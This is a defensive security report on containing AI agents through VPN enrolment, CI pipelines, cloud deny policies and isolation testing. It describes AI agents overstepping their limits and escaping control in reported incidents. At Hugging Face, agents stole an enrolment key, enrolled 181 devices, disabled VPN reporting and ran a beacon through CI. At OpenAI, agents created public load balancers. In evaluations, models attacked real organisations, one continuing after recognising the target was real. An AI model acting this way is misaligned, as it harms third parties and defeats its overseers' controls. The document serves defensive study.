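### Mesh VPNs, enrolment keys and tags

A mesh VPN replaces the gateway with a coordination server. Each device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the server. The server assigns the device an address and sends it the access rules and the public keys and network locations of other devices. The devices then usually connect to each other directly. A device acting as a subnet router can also forward traffic to a whole range of machines that don't run the VPN software.

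Employees join the VPN by logging in. An automated server has nobody to log in for it, so an administrator creates an enrolment key, a credential that lets a program register new devices. Each device that joins with the key receives the key's tags, such as "ci" for continuous integration (the automated building and testing of software). Access rules refer to these tags, so a rule can let every "ci" device reach the build servers.

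| | Traditional gateway | Mesh VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the traffic | Through the gateway | Usually directly between devices |
| What admits a device | A login at the gateway | A login or an enrolment key |
| Where the access rules apply | At the gateway or a firewall behind it | On the member devices |
| What a stolen credential gives | A session with that user's access | New member devices with the key's tags |

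Neither a gateway nor a mesh VPN is clearly safer. A gateway gives defenders one place to monitor, but it has to accept connections from the internet, so a flaw in its software can let an attacker in without a login. A mesh can have much finer rules, but anyone with a reusable enrolment key can add any number of devices. Revoking the key prevents further enrolments, but devices that have already joined normally stay connected.

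Some vendors now offer private networks for agents as well as people. Cloudflare describes Mesh as one private network for users, servers and agents, in which connected devices can reach each other at private addresses through Cloudflare's network. This is convenient for an agent that needs several internal services, but it also puts the agent on the same network as systems it must not reach, so only the access rules separate them.

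### The VPN enrolment at Hugging Face

Tailscale (2026), which makes the mesh VPN that Hugging Face used, reports that the agents found a reusable enrolment key among 136 credentials in a production secret store. The key let continuous-integration machines join the network automatically. The agents copied it to a series of outside containers and enrolled 181 devices, each with the same access as one of those machines. They did not exploit a flaw in the VPN software.

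The security company Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same total of 181 enrolments. Both accounts draw on the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The enrolments may represent fewer than 181 machines. According to the podcast Dark Perimeter's *The Sandbox That Wasn't, Part Two*, the agents kept device identities only in memory, so a container that restarted its VPN software would have had to enrol again.

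OpenAI places the agents' use of the VPN between 11 and 13 July. According to Intelliway, the agents enrolled one of Hugging Face's own compromised production machines first, at 21:23 UTC on 11 July, before the container at Modal joined. They then enrolled outside containers between 01:03 and 04:38 the next morning.

Key expiry alone may not be enough protection. The agents used the key one hour after reading the secret that contained it, so a one-day expiry would probably not have stopped them.

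NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach*, an analysis by a competing vendor, reports that the key's tag let the new devices reach internal continuous-integration subnets through subnet routers. The VPN also gave the agents a list of 22 devices, which led them to a source-control connector. Dark Perimeter points out that the tag led to the build systems, among the most sensitive parts of the network, even though an automation tag can look like a narrow permission.

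The agents failed to get into some important systems. Intelliway reports that an allowlist blocked their connection to a managed database, that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store, and that no attempt to change its cloud resources succeeded. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face found no effect on customer-facing content apart from the five benchmark-related datasets.

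These limits came mainly from controls on the systems themselves, and they don't mean the VPN access was harmless. OpenAI reports that this access got the agents past the network protections around the code repositories. The blocked connection to the managed database also doesn't show that every database was safe, because the agents had reached an internal MongoDB database before they joined the VPN, using a password stored in the worker's environment.

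### Controls on enrolment

Several controls make it harder to add a device to a VPN, but some would have made little difference in July:

| Control | Likely effect on the July enrolment | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use, expiring keys | Prevented nearly all 181 enrolments | One enrolment, if the agents used a valid key first |
| Approval of each new device | Blocked the outside containers, if the reviewer recognised them as foreign | Enrolment with a pre-approved key |
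| Device keys held in hardware | None, because the agents stole an enrolment key | All 181 enrolments |
| Tags with no default access | None, because existing rules gave this tag access | The continuous-integration subnets |
| Alerts on new devices | Earlier warning | Access until someone responded |

Single-use keys are awkward for automatically created machines because each one needs a new key, which makes a reusable key tempting. Tailscale instead recommends workload identity, in which a continuous-integration job presents a signed token from its cloud provider and the VPN assigns the matching tag. The agents controlled dataset workers, which should not have been able to obtain a continuous-integration job's identity. However, an agent that took over a continuous-integration machine could still use its access.

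If a company does need enrolment keys, a separate service can issue single-use keys one at a time. NetFoundry objects that the service's own credential can then create more keys. That is a good reason to keep the credential off every machine that handles untrusted files or runs agents' code, since a single-use key offers little protection if an agent can request another.

NetFoundry goes further and argues that stricter settings would not have changed the outcome, because even one enrolled device receives a list of other devices. This overstates the importance of the list. A device that can see a connector can't necessarily connect to it, and a rule that limited the tag to the services its jobs needed could have blocked the connection. NetFoundry's own design gives devices no such list, so an attacker has one less source of information. But it can also enrol a workload with a token, although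 the token works only once and expires after 180 minutes.

**Device approval** works well for laptops, which join rarely and have an owner an administrator can ask, but poorly for machines that join many times a day. Companies often approve those machines in advance. Creddy, a tool that issues credentials to agents, pre-approves Tailscale devices by default, although it also removes each device when it disconnects. A company that lets agents onto a VPN at all should turn off automatic approval.

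Software can do some of the checking. Tailscale's Tailnet Lock admits a device only after a trusted machine has signed its key, and a company can program that machine to check the device's address before signing. A check that accepted only the addresses of continuous-integration machines would have blocked the outside containers, but one that accepted any address in Hugging Face's cloud would have admitted the compromised production machine.

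**Hardware-held keys** stop an attacker from copying an enrolled device's identity to another machine. They would not have stopped the agents in July, which created new identities instead of copying one. A stricter version, in which the company admits only devices whose security chips it has registered, would have kept out the containers at Modal. Tailscale has turned off hardware key storage by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' machines, so administrators have to enable it.

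Tags limit access only as far as their rules do. Giving a new tag no access by default prevents accidents, but a working continuous-integration machine always needs some access. The rules should therefore name individual services instead of whole subnets, and agent workspaces should never share a tag with build machines.

The 181 enrolments from one key were conspicuous enough for an alert to detect. But build machines come and go all the time, so an alert based only on the number of new devices would also produce many false alarms. An alert for any continuous-integration device that connected from outside the company's cloud would have been more useful, although it would have missed the first enrolment that Intelliway describes.

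The agents also turned off the VPN client's reporting. Tailscale notes that if a company has enabled network flow logs, the machine at the other end still records the connection, and a mismatch between the two ends can trigger an alert. According to the times Intelliway gives, less than 41 hours passed between the first VPN enrolment and the agents' last recorded action. NetFoundry writes that the agents remained undetected for four and a half days, which is the length of the whole recorded campaign.

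### Agents on employees' laptops

An agent on an employee's laptop can use the corporate VPN without an enrolment key. When the employee connects, the operating system normally applies the new routes to every program, including the agent. The second factor doesn't block the agent, because the employee has already passed it.

The agent may also inherit the employee's sessions. Command-line tools save their logins in files, the browser keeps the employee signed in with cookies, and a helper program may hold unlocked keys for the day. An agent running under the employee's account can often use all of these. If the employee administers the cloud account or the source-control server, the agent may have a network route to that system and a valid login.

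Running the agent in a container on the laptop does not necessarily change this. *Tailscale access*, a setup guide from the Swiss university EPFL, explains that containers under OrbStack and Docker Desktop send their traffic through the laptop's network connection, so they share its VPN connection, its internal name lookup and the user's VPN identity. The guide uses this to give development containers access to a Kubernetes cluster. The containers' configuration holds only a placeholder token, because the cluster's proxy identifies the user by the VPN connection.

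This is convenient for developers and avoids storing a password, but removing every credential from the container is not enough to contain an agent, because the network connection itself authenticates the developer. A hijacked agent in such a container could send requests to the cluster as the developer.

Disconnecting the VPN while the agent works gives only partial protection. The agent could leave behind a program that runs later under the employee's account and can use the VPN once the employee reconnects.

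### Keeping the agent off the tunnel

A company can move the agent to another machine, give it a separate network on the laptop, or stop giving laptops access to the whole internal network:

| Remedy | What the agent can reach through the employee's access | What can undo the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Remote workspace | Nothing | Joining the workspace to the VPN, or forwarding the laptop's logins to it |
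| Local virtual machine with its own network | Nothing, if the laptop blocks its traffic to the tunnel | Default settings that share the laptop's connection |
| Per-application access | The applications the employee can use | An open session in a sensitive application |

With a **remote workspace**, the employee connects from the laptop to the agent's machine, which has no route back to the laptop. Remote-access tools can weaken this separation by forwarding the laptop's keys or network connections, so administrators should disable that forwarding. Employees should avoid running the agent's code on the laptop, because it would run with the VPN connected. Just opening a project in an editor can start its setup scripts.

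A **local virtual machine** suits work that needs the laptop's own hardware or has to continue offline, but its network settings need care. By default, the laptop usually forwards the virtual machine's traffic as its own, so that traffic can enter the VPN tunnel. Bridged mode gives the virtual machine its own address on the local network. This may avoid the tunnel at home, but in the office it can put the agent directly on the corporate network.

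It is safer to block the agent's traffic to the VPN and all internal addresses with a firewall on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. The agent can then use only an outbound proxy with its own allowlist. The virtual machine should not share the employee's home folder, which often contains saved logins. To check the setup, an administrator can connect the laptop to the VPN and try to reach an internal system from inside the virtual machine.

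**Per-application access** removes the laptop's general route to the internal network. The employee reaches each application through a proxy that checks the person and the device, so an agent on the laptop can't scan internal addresses or connect to a database that isn't configured in the proxy. The agent can still use any application where the employee has an open session.

A remote workspace is therefore the better default for coding agents. Per-application access is worth adding for employees, because it limits the damage if someone runs an agent on a laptop anyway. A virtual machine needs less central infrastructure than a remote workspace but leaves more settings for each employee to get wrong.

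### Google's BeyondCorp

Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known attempt to replace a corporate VPN with per-application access. Google began it after a major intrusion in 2009 and published the design in 2014. The company stopped trusting its office network, so an employee in the office goes through the same checks as one in a café.

Google keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and gives each one a certificate. When an employee opens an internal application, the request goes to an internet-facing access proxy. The proxy checks the device's certificate and the employee's login, then applies the rules for that application. Access can depend on the employee's job and how much Google trusts the device, based on factors such as whether its software is up to date.

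This puts demands on every internal application:

- It must accept traffic only through the proxy, because a direct route would bypass the checks.
- It must use the central login and stop treating an internal address as proof that a request is legitimate.
- It needs a rule stating which people may use it and from which devices.
- It must work through a web proxy, or employees need extra software to carry its traffic.

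The last requirement is often the hardest to meet for older programs that use their own network protocols. Google moved its staff in stages and first simulated the new network on their machines to find out what would stop working. A smaller company may have dozens of applications that nobody is prepared to modify. It can keep a small VPN for them, with a separate rule for each application and no access for agent workspaces.

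BeyondCorp does not protect against a hijacked agent on a trusted laptop. The device has a valid certificate and the employee has logged in, so an agent using that session can pass both checks. For the most sensitive applications, the company can require the employee to touch a hardware key, which the agent cannot do, before each dangerous action. It can also give agents their own identities and block those identities from administrative applications, but this works only if the agents cannot use the employee's session.

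## Source-control administration and cloud root access

The administrative applications that most need to be closed to agents are the source-control server's settings and the cloud account's console, because staff build and change the network through them. An agent with enough permissions in the cloud account can open the firewall between its workspace and the production database. An agent that administers source control can often do the same indirectly, because many companies describe their networks in files in a code repository and let a program apply whatever the files contain, a practice called infrastructure as code.

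An agent that can change the production application's code can reach customer data without any change to the network. The application already has a route to the database and a login for it, so the agent can make it copy the customer table. The firewall and the database will both accept the queries as normal.

### From an agent's branch to production

A coding agent usually works on a branch, a separate line of changes in the repository. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a request for the company to merge the branch into the main version. The source-control service runs automated jobs before and after the merge. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists the commands for each job, and a machine called a runner executes them.

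Agent-written content can run with more authority than the agent has at five points:

| Stage | What runs | Authority it gains | After review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Tests, setup scripts, sometimes the workflow file | The runner's secrets and network access | No |
| Review | Whatever the reviewer runs to try out the change | The reviewer's logins | No |
| Build | Build scripts | Permission to publish the finished program | Yes |
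| Deployment | Configuration files and database changes | The deployment credential | Yes |
| Production | The program itself | The application's database login | Yes |

Automated tests run a change before anyone has read it, but they are the easiest stage to overlook because they look like a safety check. On 13 July, the agents changed a private repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft pull request. OpenAI reports that this made the repository's automated job run a network beacon, a program that contacts another system to show that it is running. The agents' code ran on the company's build system even though nobody merged the pull request.

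By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can start its workflows (GitHub, 2026, *Control who and what triggers GitHub Actions workflows*). GitHub traditionally ran the version of the workflow file in the commit (the saved change) that triggered the job. An agent with write access could therefore edit both the code and the commands the workflow ran.

### Controls before the merge

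An agent's source-control token should work for a single repository and allow the agent only to push branches and propose changes. A developer's own credentials are far too broad. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that a personal SSH key, or a personal token of the older "classic" type, opens every repository its owner can reach, including their organisation's. For jobs that only copy or update code, GitHub recommends a deploy key, which belongs to one repository. In July, the agents listed all the repositories that a Hugging Face app could access and downloaded four, whereas a key for one repository would have limited them to that one.

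A protected branch is one where the server enforces rules about changes. For the main branch, the rules should block direct changes, require approval from someone other than the author, and cancel that approval if the author adds anything afterwards. Without the last rule, an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one before the merge.

Workflow files need stricter review than ordinary code, because a small edit can send a secret to an outside server. *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, tells the company's developers to treat these files as sensitive and protect them with branch rules and careful review. But protecting the main branch doesn't stop the agent from editing the copy of the workflow file on its own branch, and that copy may be the one that runs.

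In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of rules that close this gap. Administrators can list who may start workflows, including GitHub's Copilot agent, and which events may start them. The service checks these rules before a run begins, so an edited workflow file cannot override them. A trial mode shows which runs the rules would have blocked, so administrators can avoid breaking existing jobs.

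These rules don't make the tests safe to run. A sound workflow file may still run tests that the agent wrote, and the same code runs whether the agent or a person starts the job.

Unreviewed code therefore needs its own runners, which, like agent workspaces, should hold no secrets, have no route to production and last for only one job. But the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, warns that runners a company hosts itself usually have access to internal networks and may store credentials. OWASP advises companies never to use them for public repositories, where any stranger can propose a change and may get it to run.

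In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) described a different weakness in its own hosted runners, which allowed unrestricted outbound access. It planned a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine that would keep working even if an attacker gained root inside, and aimed to release a preview within six to nine months. Until a company has such a firewall, it should assume that anything a hosted runner can read may leave the network.

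The choice of trigger can also expose secrets to unreviewed code. GitHub's `pull_request` trigger runs outside contributions without the repository's secrets or write access. The `pull_request_target` trigger can give a job both, and GitHub suggests that organisations consider banning it entirely. An agent that pushes branches to the company's repository doesn't count as an outside contributor, so it avoids the `pull_request` restrictions. Making the agent work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, brings its pull requests under those restrictions.

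### Credentials after the merge

The build should start again from the approved commit on a clean runner. If it reused files from the test runner, unreviewed content could enter the release, much as it could through the cache that Cline's two jobs shared.

The deployment credential should not exist on any runner until a person has approved the change. Workload identity makes this practical. The deployment job presents a signed token that names its repository, branch and workflow, and the cloud provider issues a short-lived credential only if all three match its access policy. A job started from the agent's branch would be refused a credential because its token would name the wrong branch.

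Stored secrets are harder to limit in this way. GitHub wrote in March that secrets were tied to a whole repository or organisation. It planned to let administrators tie them to particular branches and workflows, so that a modified workflow would receive none, and to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets.

Review also has to cover all the code a workflow runs, including components from other projects. Workflows often refer to these components by a label, such as a version tag, that the other project can move to different code. A job can then run code that nobody at the company has seen, even though its workflow file hasn't changed. GitHub planned a lock file that would record the exact commit of every component, including those that other components bring in. The job would stop if any component didn't match. GitHub cited attacks on tj-actions/changed-files, Nx and trivy-action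 as evidence that intruders now target build automation.

Even with these controls, the agent's code still runs in production with the application's permissions, and the only safeguard is a person's judgement that the change is safe. A company can rely less on that judgement by having the deployment job copy a finished program into place without running any scripts from the repository. Database changes are the usual exception, so they deserve a separate approval.

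### Writing code and administering the repository

A repository administrator controls its branch rules, secrets, runners and members. An agent that can both write code and administer the repository can bypass review by switching off the approval rule, merging its own change and switching the rule back on. Afterwards the settings look the same as before, and only the audit log shows that the rule was switched off.

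A rule binds an agent only if the agent cannot change the rule, cannot give itself permission to change it and cannot act as someone who has that permission. Several permissions that sound minor fail this test:

| Permission | How an agent could use it to get past review |
|---|---|
| Manage members | Add a second account and use it to approve its own changes |
| Manage runners | Register its own machine as a runner and collect the secrets of the jobs sent there |
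| Install apps | Give administrator rights to an app it controls |
| Manage secrets | Hand a deployment credential to a job that runs its code |

The same problem arises on managed Kubernetes services, where a setting on a pod's identity can determine which cloud permissions the pod receives. Podala Narasimha recommends that a central platform team own the link between pod identities and cloud permissions, so that an agent with write access to its own part of the cluster cannot widen its permissions by editing that setting.

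Letting agents use employees' accounts also weakens review. Source-control servers can stop users from approving their own changes, but an agent using one employee's account could approve a change that another agent made from a colleague's account. Agents should have their own accounts, with no permission to approve anything. Separate accounts also make it easier for reviewers to see which changes came from an agent.

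### Cloud root, organisation administrators and cluster administrators

Cloud root is much more powerful than root on a single machine:

| Role | What it controls | What can still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud root | Everything in one cloud account, including the power to close it | Policies that the organisation sets above the account |
| Organisation administrator | The policies for all the company's accounts, and usually a way into each of them | Mostly procedures, such as approval by a colleague |
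| Cluster administrator | Every pod, secret and network policy in one Kubernetes cluster | The cloud firewall, if no credential in the cluster can edit it |

In AWS, cloud root is the root user that comes with each account. An organisation administrator works from the management account, which sits above the other accounts. Other providers have no exact equivalent of the root user, but their highest administrator roles have similar power.

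A cluster administrator can reach systems outside the cluster, although the role looks like the least dangerous of these because it covers only one cluster. The administrator can use the cloud permissions the cluster needs, for example to add machines or attach disks, and the credentials for other systems that programs in the cluster store.

### The public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud

The agents that attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July moved from the cluster to the cloud account. OpenAI says they used stolen tokens for its secrets store, cloud permissions and build system to create two kinds of public load balancer, one for web requests and one for other network connections.

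In the escape through Artifactory, the agents found an existing outbound route, whereas the load balancers were new routes in the opposite direction, from the internet to machines inside. A firewall rule that blocks connections opened by the workload does not necessarily block its replies to connections from outside. Data could therefore have left through a load balancer even with the outbound controls that stopped an agent on 9 July still in place, although OpenAI reports only a possible exposure.

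Kubernetes clusters often have permission to create load balancers so that they can request one from the cloud provider automatically when a team publishes an application. *Preventing accidental internet exposure of AWS resources part 2* (2023), a security practitioner's blog post, calls AWS's standard policy for managed clusters too permissive and names this permission as one of the more dangerous. The post describes two remedies. One is to put the cluster in a network without an internet gateway, the component that connects a virtual network to the internet, so that the cluster cannot create a public load balancer. The other is for staff to create the load balancer and let the cluster use it. OpenAI's agents used credentials from several systems, so this permission was not necessarily the cause there.

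On 20 July, OpenAI applied controls to prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers. This was the right decision because a workload that can create routes can bypass the boundaries around it, even when each one works. Just revoking the stolen tokens would have left that risk in place, since another agent might steal new ones.

A company can enforce this by putting the network in its own cloud account. In AWS, a network team can own the virtual network and share only its subnets with the account where agents run. Administrators of the agents' account can then start machines in those subnets but can't attach a gateway to the network.

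### Organisation-wide deny policies

Policies set at the organisation level can restrict even an account's administrators. AWS calls them service control policies. They grant nothing and only set an upper limit. If *G* is the set of actions that an account has granted to an identity, and *L₁*, *L₂* and so on are the limits at each level above the account, the identity can perform only the actions in

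*G* ∩ *L₁* ∩ *L₂* ∩ …

An administrator's *G* may contain every possible action, but if one of the limits leaves out creating internet gateways, the administrator cannot create one. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, this also applies to the root user of each member account.

The exceptions matter as much as the rule:

- **The management account** is exempt. A company should therefore run no workloads there, and no agent should have a credential for it.
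- **Service-linked roles**, which AWS's own services use to act in an account, are exempt too.
- **Identities from outside the organisation** are not covered. If a storage bucket's own settings admit an outsider, the policy does not stop them.
- **Turning the policy type off** detaches every policy in the organisation, and turning it back on does not restore them.

The first recommendation in AWS's *Service control policy examples* is to stop member accounts from leaving the organisation, because an account that leaves is no longer bound by the organisation's policies. The document also recommends blocking both use of the root user and changes to security services.

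Suppose a company writes this policy:

> In every account that holds agent workspaces or testing machines, nobody may create or attach an internet gateway, create or accept a peering connection, or create an internet-facing load balancer.

Now suppose an agent has taken over a cluster in one of these accounts and obtained full administrator rights there. The account also has an old public load balancer that staff once used for a demonstration. The agent makes three requests:

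| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a public load balancer for an internal service | Refused | The policy forbids it, and administrator rights cannot override the policy |
| Create an internal load balancer between two test services | Allowed | It has no public address, and ordinary testing may need it |
| Connect an internal service to the old public load balancer | Allowed | The policy forbids creating a public load balancer, not changing one |

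The policy handles the first two requests correctly, and the second shows that it doesn't have to block ordinary work. AWS has supported this distinction since 2023, when it announced conditions that can restrict users to creating internal load balancers (AWS, 2023).

The third result is a failure because the agent gets the public route it wanted. A sample policy in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (Amazon VPC)* has a similar limit. It blocks new gateways and peering, but AWS notes that it leaves open existing internet access and any access through the company's own premises. The sample also does not mention load balancers. A deny policy covers only the actions it lists, and Shevchenko, O'Sullivan and Whitaker, in *Prevent internet access at the account level*, advise updating this one frequently as AWS adds services.

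### Blocking the traffic as well as the request

Another AWS control, the public access block, would have stopped the third request from working. It blocks traffic through a network's internet gateways, whoever created them. According to AWS's *VPC BPA basics*, this also cuts off internet-facing load balancers, including existing ones. The agent could still connect the internal service to the old load balancer, but no internet traffic would reach it.

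An account administrator could normally turn this block off. A company can prevent that by setting the block through a declarative policy, which fixes a configuration for the whole organisation. AWS's *Declarative policies* explains that the cloud service maintains the configuration even as AWS adds new features, and that the policy also applies to service-linked roles, which deny policies do not cover.

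| | Deny policy | Public access block set by declarative policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Listed requests to change the cloud account | Traffic through internet gateways |
| Existing public routes | Stay open | Close |
| Service-linked roles | Exempt | Bound |
| Private routes, such as VPNs and transit gateways | Can block new ones, if listed | Stay open |
| Main weakness | Actions that nobody listed | Exclusions |

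Exclusions exempt a network or subnet from the block, and a single one can undo much of it. AWS warns that a load balancer with one excluded subnet can receive public traffic there and pass it privately to machines in subnets that are not excluded. AWS also explains that if the central policy permits exclusions, the owners of each account can create them, so an agent with administrator rights could too. *Disallow inbound and outbound internet connections to your VPCs*, also from AWS, describes a stricter version that permits no exclusions. This version is the right choice for accounts that hold agents, and workloads that need a public address can go in a different account.

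Deny policies also often have exceptions. AWS's *General examples* shows how to exempt an administrator role by name in any account. But an agent that can create or edit roles could create one with that name, or edit the existing one to give itself access. The policy must therefore also stop everyone else from creating or editing the exempt role.

The deny policy and the access block fail for different reasons, so it is worth using both. But an organisation administrator can remove both of them.

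### Protecting the administrators

The security of these policies therefore depends on a handful of people and how they log in. A password and a code from a phone are not enough, because a fake login page can collect both and use them immediately. A hardware key is a small device that stores a private cryptographic key. When the administrator touches the device, it signs a random value sent by the login page together with the site's address, so the signature does not work on any other site.

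A hardware key protects the login but not the session that follows, which an agent on the same machine may be able to use. Cloud policies that require a second factor have the same weakness. AWS publishes a sample policy that blocks users from stopping or deleting servers unless they logged in with a second factor, but an agent that takes over the session afterwards also meets that condition.

Administrators therefore need a separate device for this work, with no email, ordinary web browsing, repository code or agents. The cloud console should accept administrator logins only from such devices. Carrying two laptops or walking to a particular desk is inconvenient, but for the few people who can change organisation-wide policies, the inconvenience is small compared with the damage an attacker could do with a stolen session.

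Two-person approval protects against a mistake or a compromised device. One administrator proposes an exact change, and another approves it from a different device. Neither should be able to make the change alone, so a separate service should hold the necessary permission and use it only after both have agreed. If each administrator also has full rights, an agent with either session can make changes without approval.

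Strict controls can also lock out administrators, so AWS advises companies to test a deny policy on a few accounts at a time. An emergency account lets administrators in when the central login fails or a faulty policy blocks everyone. It should not depend on the company's identity provider, and its hardware keys should be in a safe, with a spare at another site. Any use should alert several people immediately. Staff should practise using the account, because it may not work when they need it if it hasn't been tested.

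The emergency account's credentials must never go into a secret store that workloads can read, because the July agents read such stores at both companies.

### Agents that manage infrastructure

Some agents run infrastructure, restarting failed services, adding capacity and fixing network settings, often when no engineer is awake. The objection to everything above is that such an agent is useless without administrative privileges.

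An agent that repairs a cluster usually needs less access than it seems to. It can read logs and metrics, work out what is wrong and write the fix as a change to the configuration files. After a person approves the change, a program inside the cluster fetches the approved files and applies them, a method called GitOps. The agent needs permission to open a pull request but no credential for the cluster.

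| | Direct access | Reviewed change request |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A credential that changes production | Permission to propose a change |
| If someone hijacks the agent | Damage can start at once | The attacker has to get a harmful change past a reviewer |
| Time to fix an outage | Seconds | Minutes, or longer if nobody is available |
| Undoing a mistake | Someone has to work out what the agent did | Staff can restore the previous files |

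Podala Narasimha divides an agent's tools into those that observe, those that propose and those that act. The first two kinds need no approval. Tools that act run automatically in development but need a person's approval in production, and his design forbids agents to delete production workloads. In one of his examples, a shop's checkout service starts to fail. The agent reads a summary of the logs and proposes a restart, which the gateway holds until an engineer approves it. The approval covers only that exact request and expires.

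In another example, an attacker plants an instruction in the logs for the agent to reduce the checkout service to zero copies, which would shut it down. The gateway rejects the request, or if the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's control plane does. The limits have to cover the details of a request, since changing the number of copies is an ordinary operation that is harmful here only because the new number is zero.

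The delay is a drawback, but a company can avoid it for common failures by approving narrow actions in advance, such as restarting one named service up to three times an hour. The limit matters even without an attacker, because if a database fault is causing a service to fail, an agent that keeps restarting the service can make the outage worse. Podala Narasimha proposes stopping the agent after repeated failed repairs and handing the problem to a person.

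Review can fail because people who approve dozens of requests a night stop reading them, and because a hijacked agent can propose a change whose harm is hard to see. Podala Narasimha concedes that the control against subtly harmful proposals is the quality of the review. GitOps also lets anyone who can merge changes to the repository control the cluster, so a company that adopts it has to protect the repository's settings as strictly as the cluster's administrator accounts.

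Changes to network boundaries should never be approved in advance, but an agent can draft them. Before a person reviews the draft, a program can list every gateway, peering connection and public load balancer the changes would create, then recompute which protected systems the agent workspaces could reach. That program has to run outside the repository that the agent can edit, or the agent could change the check along with the network.

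## Testing the separation and containing a breach

A map of paths shows the network that staff meant to build, but the running network may differ from it. To check that a workspace cannot reach the production database, staff therefore need to try connecting to the database from a workspace.

### Sandman's missing filter

Amazon's Sandman service can label a pod as denied outbound access. Yan and colleagues checked six running pods with this label, and all six reached the internet. The label did not block anything by itself because blocking required a packet filter, which only a modified version of the program that creates pods would install.

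An auditor relying on the labels would have counted six isolated pods. Amazon has since changed the program so that it applies the label only when it also installs the filter. Before Sandman grades a model's work, a probe inside the grading pod also tests outbound access and compares the result with the declared setting.

### Test environments left connected to the internet

A similar difference between the planned network and the actual one let models from four developers attack real organisations in 2026. The models were taking hacking tests run by the security company Irregular, each with a fictional target inside a simulated network. They had internet access even though they were not supposed to.

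The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, the evaluation's fictional company shared its name with a real domain, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later.

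The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the connection was open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also attacked a real website in an Irregular test because of a matching name. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular gave its model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed three intrusions from May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used publicly exposed credentials at the other two. Google had at first kept the incidents private on the grounds that they caused no damage (Gulf News,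 *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*).

In Anthropic's tests, the written rule made things worse because the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude took the real systems it found for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. Opus 4.7, however, recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway.

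Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to those checks, but says finding such behaviour before release remains difficult. A closed network would have prevented the intrusions whether the failure was one of operations or alignment.

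Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three, possibly because Irregular concentrates on the case with the matching name. The difference matters for the repair, because correcting one fictional name would leave the internet connection open in every other scenario. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

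Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, and an unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. Outsiders cannot check either statement. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, as saying of Irregular's account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

These cases differ from a broken sandbox, where the agent defeats an existing boundary. They also differ from AISI's July tests, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes Irregular's misconfiguration from AISI's decision to connect its tests to the internet.

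| Tests | State of the boundary | Route to the internet | Check most likely to find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, from April | Missing | A connection nobody knew was open | One connection attempt before the run |
| OpenAI, July | Present, then defeated | A new flaw in the package service | An attack exercise against that service |
| AISI, July | Open by design | A permitted connection | A review of what agents could do with it |

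A simple connection attempt would have exposed Irregular's error before the first run. OpenAI's containers would have passed the same test, because their direct route was closed. In AISI's case, the test would only have confirmed that the network worked as planned. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

### Two products tested from the inside

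IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found that the developers had relied on boundaries that failed once someone controlled the agent (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, May 2026).

| | Assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub | Platform for building agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run commands on the host platform | Anyone able to file a bug report, once the repository's owner sent it to the assistant | Any user |
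| Outbound traffic | The testers connected to an outside server | Unrestricted |
| Internal systems within reach | Storage with copies of other repositories | Sensitive resources on the host machine |
| Material left in the container | Not reported | Certificates, internal addresses and data from earlier sessions |

An attacker could hide instructions in a bug report where the owner would not see them, yet the assistant's developers had treated the owner's decision to send it the report as consent to everything the assistant then did. The developers also assumed that the company's cloud was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Unlike an ordinary application, which performs a fixed set of functions, an agent can run whatever code someone gets into its input, so a container that is adequate for the application may not be adequate for the agent.

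Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. The testers also had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, although Eykholt and colleagues say this only saved time. The results are still a good reason to start tests inside the workspace, because most of the weaknesses in the table are visible only from there.

### Automated connection attempts

The list of prohibited transitions from the reachability map can serve as a list of tests. For each transition, an automated job does the following:

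1. It starts a workspace from the same image and with the same credentials as an agent would get.
2. It connects to a permitted system, such as the package mirror. If this fails, the test itself is faulty and a later refusal proves nothing.
3. It attempts the forbidden connection by name and by address, over both IPv4 and IPv6.
4. It checks at the other end whether any traffic arrived, because a timeout may only mean that the target was switched off.
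5. It sends the result to a system that the workspace cannot alter, which blocks new runs if the connection succeeded.

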